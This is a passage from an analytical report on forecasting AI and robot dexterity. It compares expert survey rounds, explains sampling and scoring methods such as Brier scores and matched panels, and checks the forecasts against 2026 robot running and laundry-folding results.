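The other physical milestones show a different pattern from the hand tasks. The expected wait fell by 3.5 years for the race and 5.9 years for surgeons, both more than for the typical mental task. Grace and colleagues ran 39 such comparisons, of which about two should pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone. Thirteen passed, all in the direction of shorter waits, so the general shift is hard to dismiss. But the race and surgeon results passed only narrowly, and either could be due to chance.

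Longer waits can also shorten by more years than shorter ones, since a task that respondents expect in five years cannot move thirteen years earlier. In proportion, the waits for HLMI and FAOL both fell by about 35%, from about 37 years to 24 and from 142 to 93. The wait for surgeons shortened by 5.9 years from more than 30, so it fell less than the wait for HLMI both in years and in proportion. Among individual occupations, the wait for AI researchers shortened most, by almost 22 years.

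Grace and colleagues found that, over the longer period since 2016, forecast dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared, apparently the ones plotted in the 2016 article. The dates for surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson also moved later, while the date for AI researcher moved earlier. These changes do not by themselves show that researchers had grown more pessimistic about everything except their own jobs and HLMI, because three of the task dates could only move later. In 2016, the pooled forecasts for winning at poker, beating people at Angry Birds and folding laundry all fell before June 2022. The later survey was held that month, and its respondents could not forecast a date that had already passed.

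### Two definitions about seventy years apart

The surveys' best-known dates are for HLMI and FAOL, the two questions about machines that outperform people at everything.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
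| Years between the 50% dates | 77 | 104 | 69 |

HLMI requires machines that are better and cheaper than human workers at every task, and FAOL requires the same in every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, FAOL is easier to satisfy as worded, because it requires only that the machines could be built. Under both definitions, respondents are supposed to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work that is meant to be done by a human, such as jury service.

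In the 2023 survey, respondents gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 10% chance of arriving within 14 years and a 50% chance within 93 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the same chances came at 4 and 24 years. Differences between the respondents cannot explain this gap, because the organisers assigned the questions at random.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they list several possible ones, including the order of the questions. Before giving a year for FAOL, respondents gave years for four occupations and then named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is so hard to automate will probably give a late year for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question were not asked about occupations first, and may have pictured a very capable computer without thinking through what it would have to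 do.

Physical work is another possible explanation. Based on tests of the questions before the survey, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people think of handling objects when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The forecast for surgeons is consistent with this. In 2023 the pooled date for HLMI was 2047, but the date for surgeons was later than 2053. HLMI surely covers surgery, so if respondents to the HLMI question had surgeons in mind, their date should have been at least as late as the one for surgeons.

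The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last suggest otherwise. The five most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Of these, only healthcare involves much manual work. Computer scientists may naturally think of their own profession first, but if they had believed that manual work would delay full automation until the next century, more of them would have named electricians and plumbers. Physical work probably explains some of the gap, but the order of the questions seems to have had more influence.

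The remaining differences seem too small to matter much. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but they would have to expect extraordinary disruption to add 69 years. Some may have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. The longest horizon on the forms was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the organisers kept it so that the rounds would remain comparable.

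The FAOL date also depends more on the fitted gamma curves, because 2116 is 43 years after the latest year for which respondents gave a probability on the fixed-year form.

The surveys also provide a third estimate of when AI will reach human-level performance, based on how much of the distance respondents thought their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years from 2023, which is close to the HLMI forecast but far from the FAOL forecast.

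None of these dates is suitable for planning around dexterity. Respondents gave a later date for automating surgeons' work than the 2047 date for HLMI, even though HLMI by definition includes surgery, along with folding and wiring. They therefore did not treat the HLMI date as the latest date for each of these tasks.

### Dates that recede with the calendar

A forecast date is the year of the survey plus the wait:

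D = S + W

If respondents give the same wait in a survey held n years later, the forecast date moves n years later. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI barely changed, from 2061 to 2060, while the wait fell from 45 years to about 37. Over the same period, the wait for FAOL rose from 122 years to 142, which moved its date 26 years later. Reporting both the date and the wait makes this difference easy to see.

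A forecast date that moves later from one survey to the next does not prove that the forecaster is biased or has changed her mind. Suppose she believes that an event, until it happens, has the same chance of happening each year. As long as it fails to happen, her forecast wait stays the same and her date moves back by a year every year. The 2016 forecast for laundry gave a wait of 5.6 years. If that forecast assumed a constant yearly chance, and nobody had built the machine by 2022, a consistent forecaster would then have named 2027 or 2028.

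Other curves recede more slowly. If F(t) is the probability she originally gave to the event happening by year t, and it hasn't happened by then, her new 50% date is the year in which the old curve reaches

F(t) + (1 − F(t)) / 2

The invented forecast for the cup-catching robot gave 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. If no robot has caught the cup by 2030, the forecaster's new 50% date is where her old curve reaches 55%, which is the first 10% plus half of the remaining 90%. With a straight line between 2040 and 2070, that is about 2044. Her date is now four years later, only because no robot caught the cup by 2030.

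The same reasoning applies to her next forecast. She gave a 10% probability for 2030 and 50% for 2040. If the event hasn't happened by 2030, her probability for 2040 should then be (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 44%. She has become more optimistic if she says 50% again in 2030, and more pessimistic if she says 30%.

Comparing one round with the next works only if the question names a calendar year. The fixed-year questions in the AI Impacts surveys asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years, so the target year changed with each survey. The ten-year question referred to 2026 in the 2016 survey and to 2033 in the 2023 survey. An organiser who plans to repeat a question should ask about the same year, such as 2040, in every round and add later years as it approaches.

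### New people, new wording and new code

The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. If authors at the four new venues had been more optimistic, the pooled date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not. The two groups gave similar answers. Their dates for FAOL differed by about six years, much less than the 48 years by which the pooled date had moved earlier since 2022.

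Comparing the same conferences keeps the recruitment method constant, but it does not fully solve the problem because each conference attracts different people from year to year. A researcher who entered the field in 2022 because language models looked exciting could have answered the 2023 survey but not the 2016 one.

A change in question wording can also shift the forecast. People who name years give earlier dates than people who give probabilities, so a survey that asked for probabilities in one round and years in the next would produce an earlier date even if opinions had not changed. AI Impacts avoided this by using both forms in every round. A change in the mix of forms could not have produced the whole drop in 2023, because even the respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

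An organiser sometimes has to change a question, for instance because the old dexterity test used an object that is no longer sold. The safest way is to give each version to a random half of the panel in the same round. The difference between the halves measures the effect of the new wording, and the organiser can subtract it when comparing rounds. Grace and colleagues tested two versions of a question this way in 2023, when they asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research. Half the respondents saw a definition with an extra example about biased AI systems. The answers of the 1,329 respondents did not differ significantly between versions, so the researchers combined them.

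A panel of ten or twenty experts is too small for this, so each should answer both versions, as with the two forms of the timing question.

Changes in the analysis are the easiest cause to overlook. The 2022 survey originally reported 2059 for HLMI, but small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the date to 2060. This one-year correction is as large as the change in the pooled date between 2016 and 2022. The preprint of the 2023 results gives the 2016 date for FAOL as 2138 and the journal version gives it as 2136, probably because the 2016 article gives the wait as 122 years in one place and 120 in another. Organisers should run the answers from both rounds through the same program before comparing them.

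### Sampling error and questions that should stay still

Even with the same wording and code, a new sample will give a slightly different date. The question is how different it can be by luck. If respondents' dates have a standard deviation of s years and n people answer, the standard error of their average is s/√n. For two separate samples, the standard error of the change is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

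In 2016, only 30 people estimated a date for laundry folding, 35 for LEGO and 28 for the race, whereas each task in 2023 had around 250 answers. Suppose individual dates for laundry have a standard deviation of ten years in both rounds. The standard error of the average is then 1.8 years with 30 people and 0.6 with 250, and the standard error of the change between rounds is 1.9 years. A shift of less than about 3.8 years could easily be due to chance. Real answers include some extremely late dates, which make a simple average even less stable.

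The band around the HLMI curve was much narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because there were 1,714 answers instead of 461. A larger sample makes the average more precise without bringing opinions closer together, so the narrower band is not a sign of growing agreement.

An organiser can also include a question whose answer should not have changed. If that answer changes too, the new sample probably contains different kinds of people. The AI Impacts surveys have several such questions. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. The new respondents were therefore not more excited about AI in every respect. The LEGO forecast's stability between 2022 and 2023 also supports this, because general enthusiasts would presumably have predicted an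 earlier date for the robot builder too.

These checks make it likely that opinion about HLMI really shifted between 2022 and 2023, but they do not show that the new date is more accurate than the old one. People can overreact to a striking product, and the 2,778 researchers may have done so in the same way because they had all used the same chatbot.

### Asking the same people twice

A repeated panel such as LEAP shows most clearly whether people have changed their minds. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a question they had first answered about nine months earlier. It used a scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture,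 and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate an expected level. For example, a panellist who gives 30% to Level 7, 50% to Level 8 and 20% to Level 9 has an expected level of 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9.

A matched panel of 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both rounds, so new recruits cannot explain the changes in their averages. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among members of the public who answered both times, the average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The target year was the same in both rounds, so the increases do not reflect a later deadline.

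Matching each participant's forecasts across rounds also shows changes that an average hides. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. On the survey's scale, one point separates credit cards from electricity. About a quarter of the panel therefore made large revisions, but these went in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out. Two separate samples with the same averages would have shown only a small rise.

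Some of that change is probably noise. People who answer a difficult question twice rarely give the same numbers, even if they have learned nothing in between. Someone whose first answer was unusually high, perhaps because they read the question hastily, is also likely to give a lower one the second time. Organisers can estimate the noise by repeating one question after a week or two, when there has been little news. They can also ask people whose answers changed a lot for their reasons, which helps separate those who misread the question the first time from those who responded to new evidence, such as new robot hands.

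Averages and most likely answers can give somewhat different impressions of how much forecasts have changed. Among matched experts, the share whose single most likely level was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%, which sounds like a bigger change than a rise of a fifth of a point in the average level. If an expert moves from 45% on Level 7 and 40% on Level 8 to 40% and 45%, their most likely level changes, but their expected level rises by only 0.05. For a dexterity panel, the change in probability is likewise a better measure to report than the number of experts who now think a pass by 2040 is "more likely than not".

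Matched panels are also more precise. If ρ is the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds, and the spread s is the same in both, the standard error of the average change among n people is

s × √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

If the same 30 experts answer both rounds, with a standard deviation of ten years in each round and a correlation of 0.8 between their two answers, the standard error of the change in the mean forecast is 1.2 years. With two separate groups of 30, it is 2.6 years. An organiser who recruited new people each time would need 150 per round to match the precision of the repeated panel. There may not be 150 people in the world who have built and tested a dexterous robot hand and are willing to fill in a questionnaire, so surveying the same people each round is close to necessary for this subject.

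The drawback of a matched panel is that it slowly becomes unrepresentative. The 264 people who answered both times are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters the institute announced in November 2025. If those who stopped answering would have revised their forecasts differently, the matched average won't reflect that difference. A panel that never recruits will also exclude anyone who entered the field after it began, and in robotics these people may know the newest methods best.

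Recruiting newcomers is fine as long as the organiser reports them separately. If a share m of the panel answers in both rounds, and the panel stays the same size, the overall change splits into two parts:

change = m × (change among those who stayed) + (1 − m) × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

Suppose 20 experts put the chance of a pass in the dexterity test by 2040 at 33% on average. Two years later, 12 of them answer again, eight new people replace the rest, and the average is 42%. Most of the increase comes from the change in membership rather than from experts becoming more optimistic. The 12 who stayed went only from 35% to 38%, which accounts for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. The eight who left had averaged 30% and the newcomers average 48%, which accounts for the other 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 points. The newcomers may well be right, and their answers belong in the new forecast, but their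 higher average doesn't show that robot hands improved in those two years.

LEAP could apply the same method to physical work, which the repeated question about society does not mention. To show whether opinion about robots is shifting, the institute would have to ask the same members the questions from its robotics wave again, with the same wording and calendar years.

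## Checking forecasts against what robots can do

Checking whether experts were right means comparing their forecasts with what machines can do, because comparing survey rounds shows only whether experts have changed their minds. By late 2026, humanoid robots could outrun any person, but a robot built to fold towels still folded them much more slowly than a person.

### The delay between seeing and moving

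A robot can respond to an event only after a sensor has recorded it, a computer has processed the recording and a motor has started to turn. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate this delay for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which the team entered in three running events at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. The robot's head camera took 15 pictures a second, so an event between two pictures went unrecorded for an average of 33 milliseconds. The later steps added smaller delays.

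| Step | Speed | Average delay (ms) | Longest delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next picture | 15 per second | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Find the lane lines in it | 17.6 ms each | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Wait for the steering program | 100 per second | 5 | 10 |
| Wait for the running program | 50 per second | 10 | 20 |
| Wait for the next motor command | 1,000 per second | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | | 66.4 | 115.3 |

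The robot's average delay is less than a third of the 213 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues measured in people. It leaves out the time needed to expose and transfer the picture, run the steering and running programs, and build up force in the motors. Even if these steps tripled the delay, the robot would still be slightly faster than the average person.

This estimate is based on the robot's parts, not on a measurement of the robot responding to a lamp. The G1 also combined lane positions from many pictures, so it would have changed course more slowly than the table indicates. But the estimate supports an early date for the reaction-time question, because the slowest part is an ordinary camera that the builders could replace with a faster one.

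The races did not test the robots' reactions, because a person reacted to the start and gave each autonomous robot its command. Inami and colleagues note that the robots' official 100-metre times include the resulting delay.

Table tennis is a harder test. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second crosses the 2.74-metre table in 0.27 seconds. A player who needs 0.21 seconds to respond has almost no time left to swing, so people begin to move before the ball leaves the opponent's bat. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio et al., 2024) reports that a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. The robot used cameras mounted around the table, and the researchers had to change the rules because it could not serve. Its losses do not show that it reacted slowly, because a player also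 has to judge spin and choose a stroke. The result is also two years old, and the field moves quickly.

### Faster than any runner

Running provides the clearest evidence about limb speed. On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a humanoid built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The winner of the first such race, a year earlier, took 2 hours 40 minutes. In August, another Chinese humanoid, Tiangong Ultra, won the 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds, as Reuters' *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026) reports. Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) gives Tiangong Ultra's times over two longer distances.

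| Distance | Autonomous robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

All four robots steered themselves. A year earlier, according to *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says* (Peng, 2025), people had steered the sprinters by remote control, and the fastest robot had run 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives the best time from 2025 as just over 12 seconds, so official results are a safer basis for settling a forecast than a single news report. In the half-marathon, a remotely controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but Lightning won the title because the rules favoured autonomous robots.

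The records show how the best robots perform when things go well. *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 47 of the 102 half-marathon teams finished, and that many robots fell or broke down. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that even Lightning hit a barricade and fell near the end, and that people helped it up. Only seven of the 35 entrants finished the 1,500 metres in August.

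The fastest robots were also built for racing. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres, before the August games. The G1, a general-purpose humanoid, ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds, which many untrained adults could beat, and 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds. Heat was its main limit. Before Inami and colleagues added cooling plates and trained the robot to use less force at the hips, its motors shut down after about 50 metres and it fell. In 2026, the answer to a forecasting question would therefore have depended on whether it covered the best machine in the world or one that people can buy.

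A robot's running speed shows how fast its legs can move. While a foot is on the ground, it moves backwards relative to the hips at about running speed, so Tiangong Ultra's legs must have moved as fast as a champion sprinter's. Running shows nothing about arm speed and little about whether a robot can stop a limb on a target. Smith (2026), in *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time*, describes a record-breaking robot that ran into a wall after the finish. To meet the example question on limb speed, a robot's hand and foot must reach a small button quickly without hitting it too hard, and no race tests that. Current machines could probably do it, but confirming this would take a laboratory test.

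### Towels, car parts and bottle caps

The best recent result on laundry comes from Gobano Robotics, a French start-up. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that its robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap and folding them. The company says the robot succeeds 99.5% of the time and works at 68% of a human worker's speed. If it kept up that pace all shift, it folded as many towels as a person would in about 12 hours. A laundry owner may find the robot useful even though it is slower than a person.

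The scoring formula of Liconti and colleagues would give this robot 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.93, where the average person scores 1. Even with a score this close to parity, it would take more than four of these robots to match three workers' hourly output. The score also covers only towels. Shirts are harder to handle than flat rectangles because they have sleeves and a collar and may arrive inside out. The company also chooses which shift to describe, so one good shift is weak evidence about the others.

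Some home robots that do laundry depend on human operators. DeGeurin mentions Neo, which attempts chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it, so its results do not show what an autonomous machine can do.

Most car parts are easier to handle than cloth because they keep their shape, but final assembly also involves flexible wiring harnesses. Powrie (2026), in *How AI is transforming human robots*, describes Chinese work on humanoids for this stage and considers it only now conceivable that robots could do the job. Powrie gives no success rate. Even a robot that handled 95% of parts correctly would fail on one in 20, so a worker would have to watch it or correct its mistakes afterwards. A success rate would also not show how the robot's speed compared with a worker's.

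Robot hands can also exceed human hands in ways that do not amount to dexterity. AZoRobotics' *Could This Simple Robot Outmaneuver a Human Hand?* (2026) describes BioflexBot, a compressed-air gripper made from a coiled spring and a shell. It held an acupuncture needle and moved liquid with a pipette. It also turned a bottle cap almost four times as far as a human hand can, and it stretches and contracts 3.5 times as much. These figures measure range of movement, which helps with manual dexterity only if the machine can use it quickly and without a person in control. The prototype is not yet fully automated.

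These results fit the assessment in *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) that some humanoids are ready for simple assembly and inspection, but that work among the general public will need greater dexterity. None of the machines has taken a test like the example one, which uses blocks and unfamiliar fruit, cloth and bottles, so the dexterity question remains open. The towel results suggest that a robot taking the test today would be too slow to pass, even if it were accurate enough.

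### Has a robot won the five-kilometre race?

Grace and colleagues' race milestone requires AI to "beat the fastest human runners" over five kilometres of city streets, using a two-legged robot body.

The best evidence is Lightning's half-marathon, since the August races took place on an indoor track. Its time of 50:26 is 3,026 seconds, and a half-marathon is 21.0975 kilometres:

3,026 / 21.0975 = 143.4 seconds, or 2:23 per kilometre.

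Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a men's road record of 12:49 for five kilometres in 2021. That is 769 seconds:

769 / 5 = 153.8 seconds, or 2:34 per kilometre.

At its average pace, Lightning would have finished five kilometres in 11:57, almost a minute ahead of Aregawi. It would also have beaten the 12:35 that Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda ran on a track in 2020.

Lightning must have run at least one five-kilometre stretch of the race faster than Aregawi's record of 12:49. The course contained four separate stretches of that length, with about a kilometre left over. If Lightning had taken 12:49 or longer for each, those 20 kilometres alone would have taken at least 51:16, which is more than its time for the whole race. It may already have been running when it began the faster stretch, but a standing start adds only a few seconds.

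Several objections remain. Global Times calls 50:26 a "net time", which in road races usually means that the clock starts when the runner crosses the line. That would change the time by only seconds. The course had slopes, narrow sections and turns of nearly 90 degrees, so it was a fair substitute for city streets, but the robots had a lane to themselves. People helped Lightning after its fall, which a strict judge would not allow. The robot also did not race the world's fastest runners, as the fastest man in Beijing that day took 1 hour 7 minutes.

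The survey defined a task as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. A company with a robot that can run 21 kilometres at 2:23 per kilometre could surely prepare one to run five kilometres without falling, so the milestone is met under this definition.

Under this definition, the task became feasible before the race. Honor succeeded on 19 April 2026, so after 19 April 2025 it was less than a year from success. If Honor counts as one of the best-resourced laboratories, the task became feasible in 2025, when the fastest robot still needed more than two and a half hours for a half-marathon. Nobody could have known then that the task was feasible, so an organiser who wants forecasts that people can settle promptly should ask when a robot will first demonstrate the task.

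If stricter criteria required a robot to finish an actual five-kilometre street race against elite runners without help, Lightning's run would not settle the question, which would stay open until someone organised such a race.

The laundry milestone requires a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Gobano's robot is too slow, and it folds towels, while store employees mostly fold clothes. It also competed with a laundry worker, who may be faster or slower than a store employee, and the survey doesn't specify how fast the median employee folds. The milestone is nearly met for towels but not for clothes. A laboratory might be able to close the gap within a year, which would make folding laundry already feasible by the survey's definition, but the published results are not enough to establish this. It is reasonable to count the milestone as unmet at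 the end of 2026 and revise the score if a robot succeeds during 2027.

### Turning a forecast into a score

To score a forecast, the organiser chooses a date, reads off the probability that the forecast gave for the event by then, and compares it with the outcome. The Brier score is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. Anyone who answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

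The 2016 survey's forecast was a 50% chance that the race milestone would be met by 2028. Suppose one respondent agreed with that date and also gave a 10% chance by 2020. If the probability rises in a straight line, it reaches 40% by 2026. The milestone was met, so the score is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36.

The same survey's forecast for laundry was a 50% chance by 2022. A respondent who agreed, and who gave a 90% chance by 2038, would have given a 60% chance by 2026. Robots had not reached the milestone, so the score is (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. If a judge decided that the milestone was already feasible, the score would improve to (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16.

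The first respondent expected the race too late and the second expected laundry too early, but both have a Brier score of 0.36. The score measures the size of an error but not its direction, so an organiser should report the direction separately.

Scoring a forecast for only one year also ignores the probabilities it gave for other years. The race forecast gave 30% by the end of 2024, 35% by the end of 2025 and 40% by the end of 2026. If the milestone dates from April 2026, the three scores are 0.09, 0.12 and 0.36, with an average of 0.19. If it dates from 2025, when the task became feasible under the survey's definition, the 2025 score rises to 0.42 and the average to 0.29. Because the same forecast can get different scores depending on the date used, organisers need to decide how they will date a milestone before anyone reaches it.

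Organisers also need to choose the scoring dates in advance. If they scored each milestone only when a machine reached it, they would leave out every milestone that hadn't been reached, and a forecaster who gave 100% to everything would get a perfect score.

Some correct predictions cannot be scored. In October 2025 Wang Chuang, an executive at the humanoid maker AgiBot, said that a robot would beat Usain Bolt's time at the 2026 games, and one did. Peng's article gives no probability for this prediction, which would score 0 if Wang meant 100% and 0.16 if he meant 60%. Executives at other companies may have made bold predictions that failed and were forgotten.

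### Why a few results say little about a panel

A sensible forecast can score badly on a single event. The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of LEAP, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI did so in September 2026, which gives him a score of (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86. But someone who gives 7% to each of 14 events should expect about one of them to happen, so we can't tell from one surprise whether 7% was a bad estimate.

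The number of results needed is larger than most people would guess. Suppose that the true chance of each milestone is 60%, and that one panel says 60% while another says 40%. When a milestone is met, the first panel scores 0.16 and the second 0.36, and when it is not met the scores are reversed. The better panel's average advantage is therefore

0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.04

per milestone, but the difference on any single milestone is 0.20 one way or the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.196. For the average advantage to be twice its standard error, the panels need

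(2 × 0.196 / 0.04)² ≈ 96

independent milestones. The AI Impacts surveys have four physical tasks, and they are not independent, since the same technical advance could help with several of them.

Early results are also a biased sample. Suppose a panel gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that these probabilities are exactly right. About two will arrive by 2026. A critic who looks only at those two will conclude that the panel was at least seven years too pessimistic about both. The average squared error of the 2026 forecasts is 0.64 for those two milestones, but 0.16 for all ten. An organiser should therefore publish the milestones that have not arrived alongside those that have.

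The 2016 race forecast also came from only 28 of the 352 respondents, because Grace and colleagues gave each milestone to a random subset. Its error of about two or three years is some evidence of how well those 28 people forecast, but almost none of what the other 324 would have answered, and even less of what they knew about hands.

### A record built mostly on software

Far more results are available for checking forecasts about AI in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with about 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

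Some of the errors are large. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was above the average for every group on the panel, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a December 2024 survey, the successor to the 2023 round, in which the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054.

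There is strong evidence that people underestimated progress on these tests, but the ranking of forecasters is less certain. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Superforecasters also gave 2028 as the year when AI would have an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks, two years earlier than the experts. Todd reports that AI had already reached three hours in April. On this question the superforecasters predicted progress at least as fast as the experts did, so their earlier caution may not last.

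Todd also judges some of his own forecasts. Of five formal ones, three had outcomes within the ranges he gave and two were much too slow. With so few forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two about a quarter of the time, if the ranges were meant to hold 80% of the time. He correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, which suggests that a forecaster can underestimate progress on tests and still be right about the economy.

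Almost all of these questions concern mathematics, software, revenue or the use of AI at work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses another survey, which was meant to track a scenario in which AI automates AI research, also mainly a software question. One way to test whether the record also holds for robots is to divide the time an advance took by the time forecasters expected. A ratio below 1 means the advance came earlier than forecast.

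| Advance | Forecast made | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a major open mathematics problem | December 2024 | 29 years | under 2 years | under 0.1 |
| Scoring 32% on FrontierMath | August 2025 | about 17 months | 5 months or less | 0.3 or less |
| Winning a 5 km race on two legs | mid-2016 | 12 years | 9 to 10 years | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Folding laundry | mid-2016 | 5.6 years | over 10 years so far | over 1.8 |

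The two software advances came several times sooner than forecast, the race came a little sooner, and laundry is already years late. The laundry forecast would have been too early even if a robot had matched store employees in December 2026. Shortening a dexterity forecast by the ratio for mathematics would mean assuming that robot hands will beat forecasts by as much as theorem-proving did, but laundry, the only dexterity task in the table, is behind its forecast.

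The comparison is not entirely fair because the physical forecasts date from 2016 and the software ones from 2024 and 2025. Forecasters may have underestimated recent progress in every field, including robotics. The sprint results support this. The best autonomous time in August 2026 was less than half the best remote-controlled time that Peng reports from a year earlier, and a robotics executive had correctly predicted something similar. Towel folding has also improved, but there are no earlier figures from the same laundry to show how quickly.

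Todd's record is therefore a reason to widen a dexterity forecast towards earlier dates, moving its 10% date more than its median. The robotics questions that LEAP's members have already answered will be a better test, because they come from the same people and period as many of the software forecasts. Once the first robotics deadlines pass, the institute can score both sets of forecasts and see whether the panel also underestimated how fast robots would improve.

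## Judging a forecast when experts disagree

Too few forecasts about robot hands have reached their predicted dates for track records to show which experts to believe. Anyone who needs to estimate when robots will match human dexterity has to weigh the experts' arguments, and should first find out why their dates differ.

### Why the dates differ

Experts may disagree because they read the question differently, have seen different evidence, have different ideas of how progress happens, or stand to gain from different answers. The forecast's organiser can test for each of these.

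Some forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that two-legged robots would "begin to do useful work in the real world" alongside tradespeople by April 2028, according to *Why People Hate Humanoid Robots*. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, put the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away. Both could be right, because a robot that carries plasterboard for a builder may be useful without being dexterous or profitable.

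Brooks's own dates also depend on the question. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he repeats his 2018 prediction that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. In the essay on dexterity, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades humanoids will do people's manual work equally well and more cheaply. Quoting only one of these could make him look like either a moderate or a hard sceptic.

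To find out whether experts read the criteria differently, the organiser can describe borderline cases and ask each expert which ones count as a pass. For the dexterity test with blocks and unfamiliar objects, one case might be a machine that bruises a peach without breaking its skin, and another might be a machine whose maker trained it on the same kinds of fruit. If the experts disagree about such cases, the organiser should tighten the criteria and ask for new forecasts. Any differences that disappear in the new forecasts probably came from the wording.

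Disagreement is harder to trace when it comes from different evidence. An engineer who has watched an unreleased robotic hand work for a week may name an earlier year than a colleague who has seen only the demonstration film. Sharing what they know should bring their forecasts closer together, but forecasts can also converge because people want to fit in. The organiser can separate the two influences by showing a random half of the panel the evidence without anyone's forecast, and the other half the forecasts without the evidence. If the group shown the evidence converges, its members had known different things. If only the group shown the forecasts converges, its members are probably conforming.

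Experts who accept the same facts may still disagree about what follows from them. The test is to ask for conditional forecasts. Suppose the condition is that by 2032 engineers can train a robot hand in simulation and have it handle real objects it has never met. If q is the chance that this happens, h the chance of a pass by 2040 if it does, and l the chance if it doesn't, the overall forecast is

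p = q × h + (1 − q) × l

In the invented panel, expert A gave a 70% chance of a pass by 2040 and expert D gave 10%. The table shows A's reasoning and two ways D might have arrived at 10%.

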